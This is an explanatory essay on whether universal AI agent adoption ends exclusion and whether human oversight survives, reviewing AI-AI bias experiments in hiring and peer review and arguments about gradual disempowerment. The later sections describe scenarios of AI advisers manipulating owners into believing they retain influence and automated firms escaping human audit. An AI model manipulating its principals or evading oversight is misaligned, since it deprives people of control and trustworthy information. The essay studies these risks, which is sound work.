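# When Nearly Everyone Uses an AI Agent: Does Exclusion End, and Does Human Oversight Survive?

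## What exclusion, delegation and oversight mean

An AI agent is software that acts for someone. It may search listings, write to strangers, bargain over a price, book a room or pay a bill. A chatbot that only gives advice is not an agent, because its user still has to act on the advice. The renters in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How ChatGPT helped persuade one couple to move to Ardmore from Mexico* (2026) used ChatGPT and Claude as advisers. They asked for suitable suburbs and buildings, then read the reviews and made the visits themselves. Software that wrote to the landlords and agreed on the rent for them would have been an agent.

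The person or organisation an agent acts for is its principal. Both words come from the law. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) cites the standard definition, under which a human agent agrees to act "on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control", and only for the principal's benefit. Software does not agree to anything, so whatever control a principal has over an AI agent must come from how developers built it, from the principal's instructions and from supervision while it works. Other parties may also influence the agent. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, use "shadow principals" for developers, platforms and advertisers whose aims an agent may serve alongside its user's.

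An agent-to-agent exchange is one in which AI agents represent every party and no person takes part directly. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which two holidaymakers' assistants are trying to book the same accommodation for the same date. The assistants bargain through a third agent that handles the booking. One gives way and the other pays it in a virtual currency, which the first can spend on another errand that matters more to its user.

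The exclusion problem is that, where AI systems make or shape decisions, people who lack an AI agent or AI assistance may do worse than those who have it. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, found that language models, the systems behind chatbots, tend to favour goods described by a language model over goods described by a person. They sketch two futures. In the first, AI remains mostly an assistant. People who cannot or will not pay for its help with writing lose out, and everyone else pays a "gate tax", the cost of the AI access needed for equal treatment. In the second, which they call more speculative, autonomous agents take over more of the trading, and people as a class may become marginal in the economy.

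Having an agent is also a matter of degree. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes availability (whether people can get and use an agent at all), quality (how capable it is) and quantity (how many they can run at once). An agent on sale in a country may still be unavailable in this sense to someone who cannot afford it or whose language it handles badly. Universal adoption, taken literally, closes only the gap in availability. It can leave an agent quality gap, which is a difference in results that arises because one party's agent is more capable than another's.

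### Following and steering

Oversight of an agent consists of two abilities, and a principal can lose one without losing the other. The first, following, is the ability to know what the agent did and whether the result was good. The second, steering, is the ability to change what the agent does or what the whole system of agents produces.

Research on human supervision of risky AI systems offers a basis for this split between following and steering. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that supervisors are effective only if they know enough about the situation to see a risk and know a remedy ("epistemic access") and can take some action that makes a real difference ("causal power"). It adds that they must be able to stay attentive and carry out a decision, and must want to reduce the risk. Following corresponds roughly to epistemic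 access, and steering to causal power. The paper is about overseers of high-risk systems, but the distinction also applies to people renting apartments. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, likewise separates how people follow their agents from how they try to stay in control of them.

Someone who reads the full transcript of a deal an hour after the agent signed it can follow what happened but can't steer it. A working stop button gives a person the power to steer, but not the knowledge of when to press it. Following is harder than it looks because it includes judging the result. A complete log shows that the agent agreed to a rent of $2,310, but it may not show whether that was a good rent that day.

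Steering works at two levels, that of the single agent and that of the whole system. A principal steers their own agent by instructing it, setting limits, withholding approval, stopping it or replacing it. But many outcomes that matter to a principal, such as the going rent, the usual clauses in a lease and the time before an offer expires, result from the dealings of all the agents together. Tomašev and colleagues point out that no party may have a view of the whole system. They also argue that how far trouble in agent markets can spread into the ordinary economy depends on human choices, but no single actor controls it, so changing it takes collective action. The usual means are laws, common standards and organised pressure. Swartz (2026) reports in *How AI is changing the apartment search* that California, for instance, has begun to make rules on the use of AI in marketing apartments.

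Human oversight does not require a person to approve every step. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats step-by-step approval as impossible once agents carry out long chains of actions, and recommends that people decide at points chosen by how risky and reversible an action is. Engineers have long thought about automation this way. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) draws on Sheridan's theory of supervisory control, in which the human operator of an automated system becomes its supervisor, and notes that the theory developed around physical systems with a clear ground truth. An operator can check a boiler's pressure on a gauge, but no comparable instrument shows whether an agent has negotiated a good lease.

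So a person may properly step back from the details, but oversight suffers when the checks that remain stop working. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in its details, and if the agent does something irreversible before it asks, the user is only being notified and has no control. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) likewise criticizes oversight in which the human "in the loop" gets the wrong evidence or arrives too late. As agents multiply, so do their actions and messages, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that this gives reviewers more to get through and makes it harder to understand. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that emergency stops and rollbacks may fail where agents take irreversible actions.

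Hollowed-out oversight means that people keep the formal right to approve or stop their agents but can no longer follow or steer them. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for the remaining choices, which only seem to influence the system. Because the definition depends on what people are able to do, oversight can be hollowed out even when there is an approval button, and someone who rarely presses the button may still be able to follow and steer the agent.

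### One lease, three times

Suppose a tenant wants an apartment advertised at $2,400 a month for twelve months. She hopes to pay $2,300 and to be able to leave early if she loses her job.

**Nobody has an agent.** The applicant calls the landlord, sees the place and asks to rent it. She is already the weaker party, because the landlord knows local rents better and has signed many more leases. An applicant with little free time or poor English is weaker still. But nobody loses out for lack of an agent. The applicant can check most of what happens because she takes part in it. She hears the refusal, can ask for the reason, and reads the lease before she signs. She can also raise her offer, argue or walk away. She has almost no influence over the city's rents by herself, but she has a vote and perhaps a tenants' association, and every landlord still needs some person to say yes.

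**The landlord and half the applicants have agents.** The landlord's agent now sets the asking rent, answers enquiries and ranks the applications. Parts of this already exist. *AI Is Changing Home Buying and Renting* (2025), from the US government's audit office, GAO, describes AI tools for setting rents and screening tenants, and warns that AI in rent setting may reduce renters' ability to negotiate. *Chatbots are becoming a new reality for renters* (Bisaha, 2026) reports on landlords who use chatbots to deal with tenants, and on a renter who just wants help from a human. The evidence that applicants use agents is weaker and anecdotal. *San Francisco Renters Deploy AI Agents in a Desperate Apartment Hunt* (2026), an unsigned local story from Focal News, cites a property manager who suspected that an agent was behind an application that arrived two minutes after the listing.

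If the tenant is in the half without agents, she is at a disadvantage, because other applications arrive sooner and the landlord's agent may rank them higher for their wording. She can read the lease if she is offered one, but she has little chance of learning why she ranked fortieth. She can rewrite her application, ask for a person, or get her own agent, which would solve her problem but add one more agent to the market. An applicant who already has an agent is better off and can still follow what it does fairly well, since a handful of negotiations leaves a record short enough to read in an evening. And because half the applicants still write for themselves, the landlord has a reason to keep a person answering the phone.

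**Everybody has an agent.** This stage is a projection. Adoption is growing but far from universal, and in an August 2026 version of their paper, Sharp and colleagues still describe agents as not yet widely deployed. Overnight, the tenant's agent deals with the agents of sixty landlords, which are also dealing with the agents of several thousand other applicants. In the morning, she finds one lease on her phone, with a button to approve it. The rent is $2,310 a month for fourteen months, and leaving early costs two months' rent.

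Nobody is worse off for lacking an agent any more, although a tenant with a cheap agent may have faced a landlord with an excellent one. The tenant can check the terms of her lease and read her agent's account of how it got them, but that account comes from the system she is trying to check, and the full record runs to thousands of messages. She cannot see the rival bids or the landlord's instructions. If her agent trades concessions between errands, like the assistants in the holiday example, she cannot judge the lease on its own either, because the agent may have accepted the exit fee in return for credit that it spent on her car insurance.

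She can forbid her agent to accept an exit fee above one month's rent, and a faithful agent will obey. She can also switch to another agent or refuse the lease, at the risk that someone else's agent takes the apartment within seconds. But if the agents for tenants and landlords have made fourteen-month leases with heavy exit fees normal across the city, no instruction to her own agent will change that, and ordering it to hold out for the old terms may leave her with no offers. The landlord is in much the same position. He has his own summary and button, and his empty apartment costs him money every week.

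Whether this is hollowed-out oversight depends on facts the story doesn't give. If her limit on the fee reliably changes the offers she gets, if an independent check can show that $2,310 was reasonable, and if the city can make every agent comply with a cap on exit fees, she has lost little and saved several weekends.

### Two answers

The equal-footing answer is that universal adoption ends the exclusion problem and gives ordinary people more say than they had before. *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, by Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, gives the fullest statement of this view. Krier argues that transaction costs, the effort of finding the other party, agreeing on terms and enforcing them, keep most people out of most bargains. A personal advocate agent would bring these costs close to zero. The agents of 10,000 residents could then immediately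 form a coalition and name a common price to a polluting factory. Governments or charities could supply baseline agents to the poor, much as they supply public defenders, and users would soon abandon agents that served someone else.

Others partly share this hope. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) expect that agents could give ordinary users the kind of help that lawyers, brokers and personal assistants now give mainly to the wealthy, if platforms do not block the agents. In *The Coasean singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2026) expect large savings in transaction costs. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, envisions agents as "our faithful representatives". An AI representative is an agent that is aligned with one person's interests and can bargain and advocate for that person.

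According to the shared-risk answer, universal adoption may remove the disadvantage of having no agent, but all principals then share a different problem, because none of them can follow or steer the dealings that shape their lives. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) presents the broader hypothesis that people gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their participation. It argues that these systems can drift away from human interests even while each AI does exactly what its instructions require, in which case a faithful agent would not be enough to protect the tenant.

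The two camps share some ground. Kulveit and colleagues list AI delegates that advocate for people among the possible remedies. Krier borrows from Tomašev and colleagues the idea of agents that transact too fast for direct human oversight, and treats this as the setting in which a personal advocate becomes useful. The two camps differ in what they predict will happen to the people these agents represent.

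| As nearly everyone gets an agent | Equal-footing answer | Shared-risk answer |
|---|---|---|
| Disadvantage of people without AI help | Shrinks towards nothing | May shrink as well |
| Following | People can tell a good agent from a bad one, at least by its results | People check less as volume grows, and miss poor results |
| Steering one's own agent | Instructions and the threat of switching change outcomes | Approvals and vetoes remain but seldom change anything |
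| Steering the whole | Coalitions and votes through agents give people more say over common terms | Prices and terms settle where no principal chose, even with obedient agents |

Only evidence on the lower three rows can help decide between the equal-footing and shared-risk answers. A study that finds people with agents on level terms with one another, which is the top row, fits either answer, because those people may all be equally unable to influence the result. Krier's argument depends heavily on following in particular, because competition drives out disloyal agents only if their users, or someone acting for them, can recognise disloyalty. Evidence that people routinely fail to notice a bad deal would considerably weaken the equal-footing answer. The shared-risk answer would be weaker if principals with many agents at work still caught the errors that mattered, and if collective rules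 changed what the agents produced.

Both answers could also be too optimistic about exclusion. Tomašev and colleagues cite early studies in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals for their users. If that pattern holds at scale, a tenant with a weak agent might be little better off than she was without one.

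## Experiments on the penalty for having no AI agent

The experiments closest to the tenant's problem measure the penalty for writing without AI help, which is probably only part of the penalty for having no agent. Researchers give an AI system two comparable texts, one by a person and one by a language model, and count how often it picks the model's. An agent would also bring speed and persistence to an apartment search, which these experiments don't test.

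### Products, abstracts and films

Laurito and colleagues collected 109 product listings from an e-commerce site, 100 abstracts of scientific papers and 250 film plot summaries from Wikipedia. Five language models then wrote their own versions. For each product, GPT-4 first reduced the human listing to a list of features, and the writing model saw only the title and that list. For each abstract, the model got the rest of the paper and a target length, because its abstracts were otherwise two to three times as long as the originals. For each film, it got only the title and the year, so the two summaries may not contain the same facts, which makes the film comparison the least controlled of the three.

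The same five models also made the choices. Each was asked to recommend one of two products, papers or films, with a prompt modelled on what a user might ask an assistant. Both texts in a pair described the same item, so only the presentation differed. For comparison, 13 research assistants, six for each kind of item, did the same task without knowing who had written each text.

| Item | GPT-4's text: people chose it | GPT-4's text: models chose it | GPT-3.5's text: people chose it | GPT-3.5's text: models chose it |
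|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Paper | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Film | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

Laurito and colleagues count as bias only the gap between the models' choices and the people's. With GPT-4's texts, that gap is 53 percentage points for products, 17 for papers and 12 for films. With GPT-3.5's texts, it falls to 37 points for products and 11 for papers, and disappears for films. The effect is largest for product listings, which are also the texts most like an apartment advertisement. The human data are limited, and Laurito and colleagues call them preliminary.

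A model choosing between two options often favours one position regardless of content. GPT-4 chose the first film summary about 73% of the time, and Llama 3.1 did the same with products. Laurito and colleagues therefore showed every pair in both orders. This keeps position from favouring either side, but it also pulls the result towards 50%. They give the example of a selector that takes the first text 80% of the time regardless of content and picks the AI text in nine out of ten of the remaining cases. It picks AI text 58% of the time overall (40% plus 18%), although it prefers AI text 90% of the time when it chooses by content.

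Order bias has a large effect in practice. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed the raw counts and found that order alone decided a median of 40% of the items in the runs that recorded positions. This is a reason to distrust any single percentage in the study, but not to think that the preference for AI text is an artefact.

A more serious objection is that the AI text may be better. Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, argued that amateurs' prose may be less polished than a model's even when the substance is equal, and that a model trained to communicate effectively may just be favoring effective communication. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Yu et al*, answered that sellers often hire professionals to write product listings and that academics work hard on their abstracts. They also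 pointed to the human judges, arguing that if AI text is more effective only with AI readers, that is the risk they set out to study.

The reply works well for products, where people picked the AI version only about a third of the time. It is weaker for papers, because people also tended to prefer GPT-4's abstracts, and half a dozen judges are too few to establish how much of the 17-point gap is real.

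Yu also doubted that the models were reacting to who wrote the text rather than how it was written. Kulveit and colleagues largely accept this, and describe a possible "halo effect" in which AI style makes the thing described look better. Later evidence supports the style explanation. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), a study of literary style, AI models chose the AI text only 29.8% of the time when it was correctly labelled as AI-written, and 64.1% of the time when it was falsely credited to a person. So a model can favour AI prose while marking down text it believes an AI wrote.

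### Résumés

The penalty could harm people most in hiring. For *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 real résumés from a résumé-building site, all written before generative AI was widely used. They had language models rewrite the opening summary, within the usual range of human lengths, and left the work history, education and skills unchanged. Each model then chose between its own summary and the applicant's.

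A model might prefer its own summaries because they are better written, so the researchers also estimated the preference at equal quality, using statistical controls for length, vocabulary, tone and overlap with the rest of the résumé. They defined the bias as the probability that a model picks its own text minus the probability that it picks the other one. The bias ranged from 67% to 82% for the five larger models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4o's bias of 82% means that it would choose its own summary 91 times in 100 and the human one nine times. Smaller models showed far less bias, and the smallest showed none.

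Measures such as word count and tone capture quality only roughly, so for three of the models, Xu and colleagues also asked human annotators which summary was better. The models still chose their own summaries when the annotators preferred the applicant's. The bias was weaker but still present when the models only polished what the applicant had written, which is probably how most people use them.

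Xu and colleagues call the effect self-preference, meaning a model's tendency to favour its own text over comparable text by people or other models. But comparing a model's own text with a person's can't show whether the model favours its own prose or AI prose in general. The difference matters a great deal for adoption, because an applicant can avoid the penalty with any competent model if selectors favour AI prose in general, but needs the same model as the employer if they favour only their own.

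When Xu and colleagues compared models with one another, the bias was smaller and inconsistent. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries by 12% over GPT-4o's and by 15.5% over Llama 3.3's, while GPT-4o favoured DeepSeek's summaries over its own. None of these effects was statistically significant when human annotators were the standard of quality.

Żatuchin's reanalysis supports the same conclusion. Laurito and colleagues had used the same five models as writers and selectors, so he could check whether a model chose its own text more often than expected, given how often all selectors chose that text and how often that model chose AI text overall. The difference was 1.9 percentage points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the design would very probably have detected a difference of five points. All five selectors chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95%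 of the time. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and he declares that the answer bears on his business, but anyone can recompute his figures from the public data.

To test how the bias would affect a shortlist, Xu and colleagues simulated hiring in 24 occupations, 30 times each. Each run entered five candidates twice, once with the human-written summary and once with a summary written by the screening model. The model then chose four of the ten résumés for interviews. An unbiased screener would pick two of each kind on average. Depending on the occupation, applicants who used the screening model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants with human-written résumés. The gap was widest in fields such as sales and accounting and narrowest in agriculture and the car trade.

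Each person appears only once in a real applicant pool, so these percentages are a rough guide at best. They also compare AI users with people who wrote for themselves, so they don't show that applicants who used the evaluator's model would have done better than applicants who used a different one.

Employers can reduce the penalty without applicants having to buy anything. Telling the models to ignore whether a person or an AI wrote the résumé cut GPT-4o's bias from 82% to 61% and Llama 3.3's from 79% to 30%. Combining each model's vote with those of two small models that had little bias lowered it to 30% for GPT-4o and 23% for Llama 3.3.

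### Newer models

All the selectors discussed so far date from 2024 or earlier, so these results are best read as evidence about older models. Fewer studies have tested how recent models choose between human and AI text, and two studies of academic peer review reached different results.

In *LLM-REVal* by Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), whose current version uses models from 2026, an AI research agent wrote papers on the same topics as 100 human papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference. The agent predicted its results instead of running experiments, and the researchers capped each predicted improvement at the matching human paper's improvement. GPT-5.5, acting as a panel of reviewers, still gave the AI papers significantly higher scores. The pattern held when the researchers checked it with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but human reviewers did not share the preference.

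*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) analysed over 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from real peer review at three conferences. It found that AI-assisted reviewers did not favour AI-assisted papers once paper quality was controlled for. Without that control, a reviewer's use of AI was associated with a rating 0.25 points higher for human papers and 0.63 points higher for AI-assisted ones. AI-assisted reviewers were lenient towards weak papers of every kind, and AI-assisted papers were more often weak.

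The two findings are compatible because Li and colleagues had a model make the whole judgment, whereas Sharma and colleagues treat the AI-assisted reviews in their data as written by people with some help from AI. When Sharma and colleagues had models write entire reviews, the ratings barely separated good papers from weak ones, and human reviewers who used AI were much less lenient than the models. The preference for AI text may therefore matter much more where nobody reads the applications before the machine has sorted them. That would make the second and third versions of the lease story worse for a tenant who writes her own messages, and it is a reason to care whether a landlord keeps a person involved.

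### The gate tax as adoption spreads

In the first of the two futures that Laurito and colleagues describe, the penalty works as a gate tax. To avoid the penalty, people need the money, confidence and know-how to use a good model. The tax also harms those who can pay it, because they spend money only to avoid a selector's mistake. It may fall hardest on people who already face discrimination. Laurito and colleagues could not rule out that some of the bias is a reaction to signs of class, ethnicity or nationality in human prose, which a model's prose lacks.

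In the second future, AI agents and the firms built around them may keep the best text generation for themselves, so that individuals cannot buy it. Agents that favour one another's messages would deal more and more among themselves, and a person who misses one deal would have less capital and fewer contacts for the next. Wide adoption is a remedy for the first future, but it helps in the second only if the agents that ordinary people can get are about as good as the ones firms keep.

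Economists have long had reason to expect such a bias to fade, because a selector who passes over good candidates should lose out to competitors who don't. Laurito and colleagues cite later models with market frictions, in which biased selectors survive.

A toy model shows what adoption does to the gate tax if the bias does not fade. Suppose that many applicants compete for few places and that a share *a* of them have AI help. The selector gives each of these adopters *w* times the weight of an applicant without help. The average weight in the pool is then *aw* + 1 − *a*. An applicant's chance, relative to the average chance, is their own weight divided by that figure:

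- for an adopter, *w* / (*aw* + 1 − *a*)
- for a non-adopter, 1 / (*aw* + 1 − *a*)

Let *w* be 1.5, which lies within the range of Xu and colleagues' simulation if "23% to 60% more likely" is a ratio of two chances. (Elsewhere they use the phrase for a difference between two rates. If they mean that here too, the true ratio is higher and 1.5 is cautious.)

| Share with AI help | Adopter's relative chance | Non-adopter's relative chance |
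|---|---|---|
| Almost nobody | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 1.43 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 1.03 | 0.69 |
| Almost everybody | 1.00 | 0.67 |

With 1,000 applicants for ten places, the average chance of getting a place is 1%. The first applicant to use AI help has a 1.5% chance. When everyone uses it, the unequal treatment ends and each applicant's chance returns to 1%, but paying for the help has become a general cost of applying.

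The last person without AI help has a 0.67% chance, a third lower than at the start, even though her application hasn't changed. More than half of that loss came before adoption reached 50%. At every stage, an adopter has one and a half times the chance of a non-adopter, so the pressure to adopt never eases. Adopting early raises an applicant's chance above the average, while adopting late only brings it back to the average.

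The toy model holds *w* fixed, but in reality it could change. Employers who used the instructions or voting panels that Xu and colleagues tested would lower it. The model also ignores the possibility that adoption could make selection worse overall. Galdin and Silbert studied the freelance marketplace Freelancer.com and found that once AI made good applications easy to write, employers could learn little from them, and high-ability workers were hired 19% less often.

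### When everyone has a model, but not the same one

The same formula can describe a world in which everybody has AI help. Let *a* now be the share of applicants who use the selector's own model, and *w* the extra weight that the selector gives them. If *w* were again 1.5 and 30% of applicants used the selector's model, their relative chance would be 1.30 and everyone else's 0.87. So 70% of applicants would still be at a disadvantage even though everyone had AI help. To escape it, they would have to find out which model the selector uses and switch to it.

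For this kind of penalty, though, a *w* of 1.5 is almost certainly too high. Żatuchin found no detectable premium for a selector's own model. DeepSeek-V3's 12% bias against GPT-4o amounts to choosing its own text 56 times in 100. Shortlists also seem to weaken such preferences heavily, since GPT-4o chose its own text over a person's about ten to one in pairs, but the simulated shortlists show no ratio close to that. With *w* at 1.1, the two relative chances would be 1.07 and 0.97.

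Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) tested this situation directly, with much newer systems, in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates in each of ten jobs. Nine of those models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the letters from 1 to 10. Every candidate had AI help, and for each candidate only the model writing the letter changed.

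The evaluators largely agreed on which models wrote the better letters. When they saw only the letter, Gemini 3.5 Flash raised its candidates' scores by 0.45 points relative to the average writer, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that runs on a laptop, lowered them by 0.53. When the evaluators could also see the CV, the largest advantage shrank to 0.12 points. Self-preference then stood out more, but it varied a lot between evaluators. DeepSeek V4 Flash gave its own letters an extra 0.22 points, while Claude Haiku 4.5 gave its own letters no extra points.

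Small differences in score can still keep someone from getting an interview. Pagan and colleagues gave the 25 stronger candidates for each job letters by Llama 3.1 8B, and the 25 weaker ones letters by DeepSeek V3.2. This was the worst pairing they found, and on average it pushed 1.8 of the stronger candidates out of the top 25. Random variation in the scores displaced about two more, even when both groups used the same model. Candidates who lose a place this way would not know why.

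The small local models did worst, and Pagan and colleagues treat them as representing applicants who cannot pay. That probably overstates the divide, because several of the large chatbots have free versions. The evaluators most rewarded letters that closely followed the wording and content of the job advertisement. Once the researchers accounted for such features, which model wrote the letter explained almost nothing more. An applicant with a weak model and good instructions might therefore recover much of the difference, although the study did not test this.

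Near-universal adoption would thus end most of the penalty for writing without AI, because few people would still be doing it. A smaller penalty would remain for having a weaker model, or occasionally the wrong one. This agent quality gap is mildest for cover letters, because each is a single document that a person can still read and improve. When agents also bargain, a weaker one can get its user a worse price.

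### People who refuse

People who could have an agent but don't want one are in the position of the last holdout, and the figure of 0.67 may overstate their chances. It applies only if the selector still accepts applications from people. Once only one applicant in a hundred writes her own application, a landlord loses almost nothing by closing the phone line, which removes the holdouts from the pool altogether. These experiments can't measure that loss because the selector reads every text in them.

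Labelling an application as human-written might offer some protection to people without an agent, because the models in *The human-authorship halo* favoured text they thought a person had written. But anyone can claim to have written their own application, so if the label helped, people with agents would use it too and it would stop helping.

People who use AI but say they are careful with it may also be penalized. In *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a language model to produce four versions of the personal statement in each of 566 résumés, keeping the qualifications the same. One version expressed trust in AI, another described practical everyday use, a third did not mention AI, and the last stressed checking AI output and keeping people in charge of decisions.

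Every screening model in the test favored the other versions over the cautious one. Gemini 3 Flash chose the version that did not mention AI over the cautious version by a net 58 percentage points, Claude 4.5 Sonnet by 62, and GPT-4o by only 13. Applicants who did not mention AI were also penalized relative to everyday users. Gemini 3 Flash favored the everyday user by a net 72 points, and the pattern extended to jobs such as chef, where skill with AI hardly matters. The résumés were otherwise identical, and Mao and colleagues found that real differences in qualifications limit the effect.

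The researchers also simulated company boards, using GPT-4o to play the members. Boards of AI-trusting members approved 86.5% of fatally flawed proposals, compared with 14.9% for boards of cautious members. This result follows almost directly from the instructions, because the researchers had told the cautious members to value verification. The hiring result does not have this weakness. If screeners in actual use behave the same way, employers who rely on them will hire fewer of the people most inclined to check an AI agent's work.

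## The argument that people lose control when agents deal with agents

Wide adoption would shrink the penalty for having no agent, but it would also have agents deal with each other in place of people. Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could matter, since markets, governments and cultures have served people tolerably well partly because they could not run without them. They support this with reasoning and historical analogies, but have no measurements of agents at work.

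### Two ways in which people keep institutions in line

Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" to mean the degree to which a system, whether software or an economy, gives people what they want. People maintain alignment explicitly when they vote, strike, boycott a company or choose one product over another. They also maintain it implicitly because the economy needs them. Firms have to pay workers, who spend their pay on what other firms make, so an economy that stopped supplying what people wanted would soon lose its workers and customers. In the United States, consumer spending accounts for about 70% of GDP, and labour's share has stayed near 60% for over a century.

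States need people too, as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that treats its citizens badly enough risks its army refusing orders. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on oil revenue or similar income, as a sign of what happens when this dependence weakens. Such governments need less from their citizens, so they can more easily ignore them. Culture has had a similar safeguard. Customs and beliefs spread only through people, so a belief that ruined its community tended to disappear along with it.

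AI could weaken both kinds of alignment. A strike loses its force if software can do the work, and a vote loses some of its force if officials rely on AI to draft and interpret laws. The implicit kind weakens as AI systems earn the profits that fund the state, staff its offices, and make and pass on its culture. Kulveit and colleagues think this second loss may matter more and will be harder to notice, because nobody has ever seen a society without implicit alignment.

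Universal adoption of agents doesn't cause all of this. The tenant's agent replaces her in the bargaining, but she still pays the rent out of her wages, and the landlord still needs someone to live in the apartment. Much of the paper's argument depends on AI taking over jobs, which could happen with or without personal agents. Delegation by itself causes a smaller loss, because it removes only the questions, refusals and exceptions that people contribute when they handle things in person. The argument is therefore weaker if people keep their jobs after adopting agents than if they lose them.

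### Relative and absolute disempowerment

In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable or even grow richer while their share of influence shrinks. They might live on investments or a basic income while AI systems make most economic decisions. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure basic needs or freedoms. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land and energy, or the law might become so complex that nobody could understand it without AI.

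Kulveit and colleagues use Indigenous peoples in North America as an example of relative disempowerment in culture. Modern tools have helped these peoples make more elaborate traditional art, share it more widely and build stronger ties between tribes, yet their cultures remain marginal within the states around them. The researchers concede that a comparable future for human culture as a whole would not obviously be bad in itself, but they worry that people would be less able to correct the culture if it turned harmful.

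The relative version of the argument predicts rising incomes and better services, so they can't refute it. A tenant could get a nicer apartment for less money and still have lost all influence over what a normal lease contains. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose other measures, such as the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, the amount AI systems spend without supervision, and the complexity of legislation.

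### Earlier versions

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described this worry before it had a name. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he argued that machine learning makes it much easier to pursue goals that people can measure quickly. For example, persuading someone is easier to measure than helping them find out what is true, and a fall in reported crime is easier to measure than a fall in crime. In his scenario, as trial-and-error optimisation outpaces human reasoning, shareholders own increasingly profitable companies while their advisers manipulate them into believing that they have influence. Leaders may eventually find that they have only nominal authority over institutions they don't control. Christiano presents all this as what happens if nobody solves "intent alignment", the problem of building AI that tries to do what its operator wants, so the essay gives little direct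 support to a worry about obedient agents.

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) describes a hypothetical "production web". Companies adopt software that automates management, and the most automated ones close deals fastest and prefer equally fast partners. Companies that insist on human workers fall behind. Eventually, automated firms in mining, construction, freight and manufacturing supply one another and need nothing from anyone else. Auditors find no paper trail that a person could read, and board members can't tell whether the firms still serve people or only appease them. By the time the harm is plain, people depend on the web too much to switch it off easily.

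The production web is fictional, so it proves nothing about real firms, but it shows how traders that act quickly could gradually come to deal mainly with one another without anyone planning to exclude people. Kulveit and colleagues extend the idea from companies to culture and the state.

### From universal adoption to drift, in five steps

Kulveit and colleagues write about AI in general and don't start from a world in which everyone has an agent. A route from that world to a loss of control has five steps. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn that evidence for one step of such a route does not automatically support the rest. If each step had an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones had happened, the whole route would have about a 33% chance.

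**1. Agents get better results than people who deal for themselves.** Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make faster and better decisions about suppliers, investments and much else. They also expect people who don't use AI to be at a growing disadvantage in social life as others communicate through it, until some activities are as hard to enter without AI as a court is without a lawyer. This step depends on agents achieving what their principals care about and on the other side accepting them. The selection experiments support only a small part of it, because they did not test bargaining.

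This step would fail wherever people value the dealing itself. A landlord, for example, might want to meet the person moving in upstairs. It would also fail if the law guaranteed everyone equally good terms from a human. And it may come later than the simple version of the argument suggests, since Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, expect people to compete first with teams of humans and AI assistants, and only later with autonomous agents. Until then, a person would still be there to notice a strange clause.

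**2. Competition penalises pauses for human review.** Kulveit and colleagues argue that firms that keep strict human oversight will probably lose out to firms that give it up. Similarly, a tenant who wants a night to consider an offer loses the apartment to someone whose agent is allowed to sign immediately. This assumes that the time saved is worth more than preventing the mistakes a person would have caught. If those mistakes are expensive enough, firms that keep human oversight will outcompete those that don't.

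A rule that applies to everyone can also prevent this step. If every offer had to stay open for 24 hours, nobody would lose an apartment by waiting that long. A city can impose that rule on its landlords fairly easily, because they can't move their apartments elsewhere. Rival states and firms that trade across borders would find it much harder to agree on a pause. Kulveit and colleagues add that the more value a restriction sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it.

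**3. The dealings become too fast and complex to follow.** Without pauses, the number of dealings can grow as fast as the computers allow. Kulveit and colleagues think that close supervision may then fail, and that any review may depend on still more AI. Complexity alone does no harm, since a diner can judge a meal without following what went on in the kitchen. It matters when the result is also hard to judge, as with a rent that depends on bids the tenant never sees.

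People could regain some of their ability to follow the deals in several ways. Cities could require standard leases with few terms, or inspectors could examine a small random sample of deals in depth. An independent AI auditor could also compare both sides' records. People would still have to trust an AI, but testing one auditor thoroughly is easier than testing thousands of agents.

**4. Agents adapt to one another.** Once most offers go from agent to agent, terms spread if other agents accept them. Kulveit and colleagues make this argument about culture, where they expect AI to favour material that AI systems can easily understand and pass on. Leases could change in the same way. If tenants' agents seldom object to exit fees, landlords' agents that demand them do better, and the fees become standard without anyone deciding that they should. Developers who update agents using records of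 successful deals produce the same effect, even if the agents don't learn while in use.

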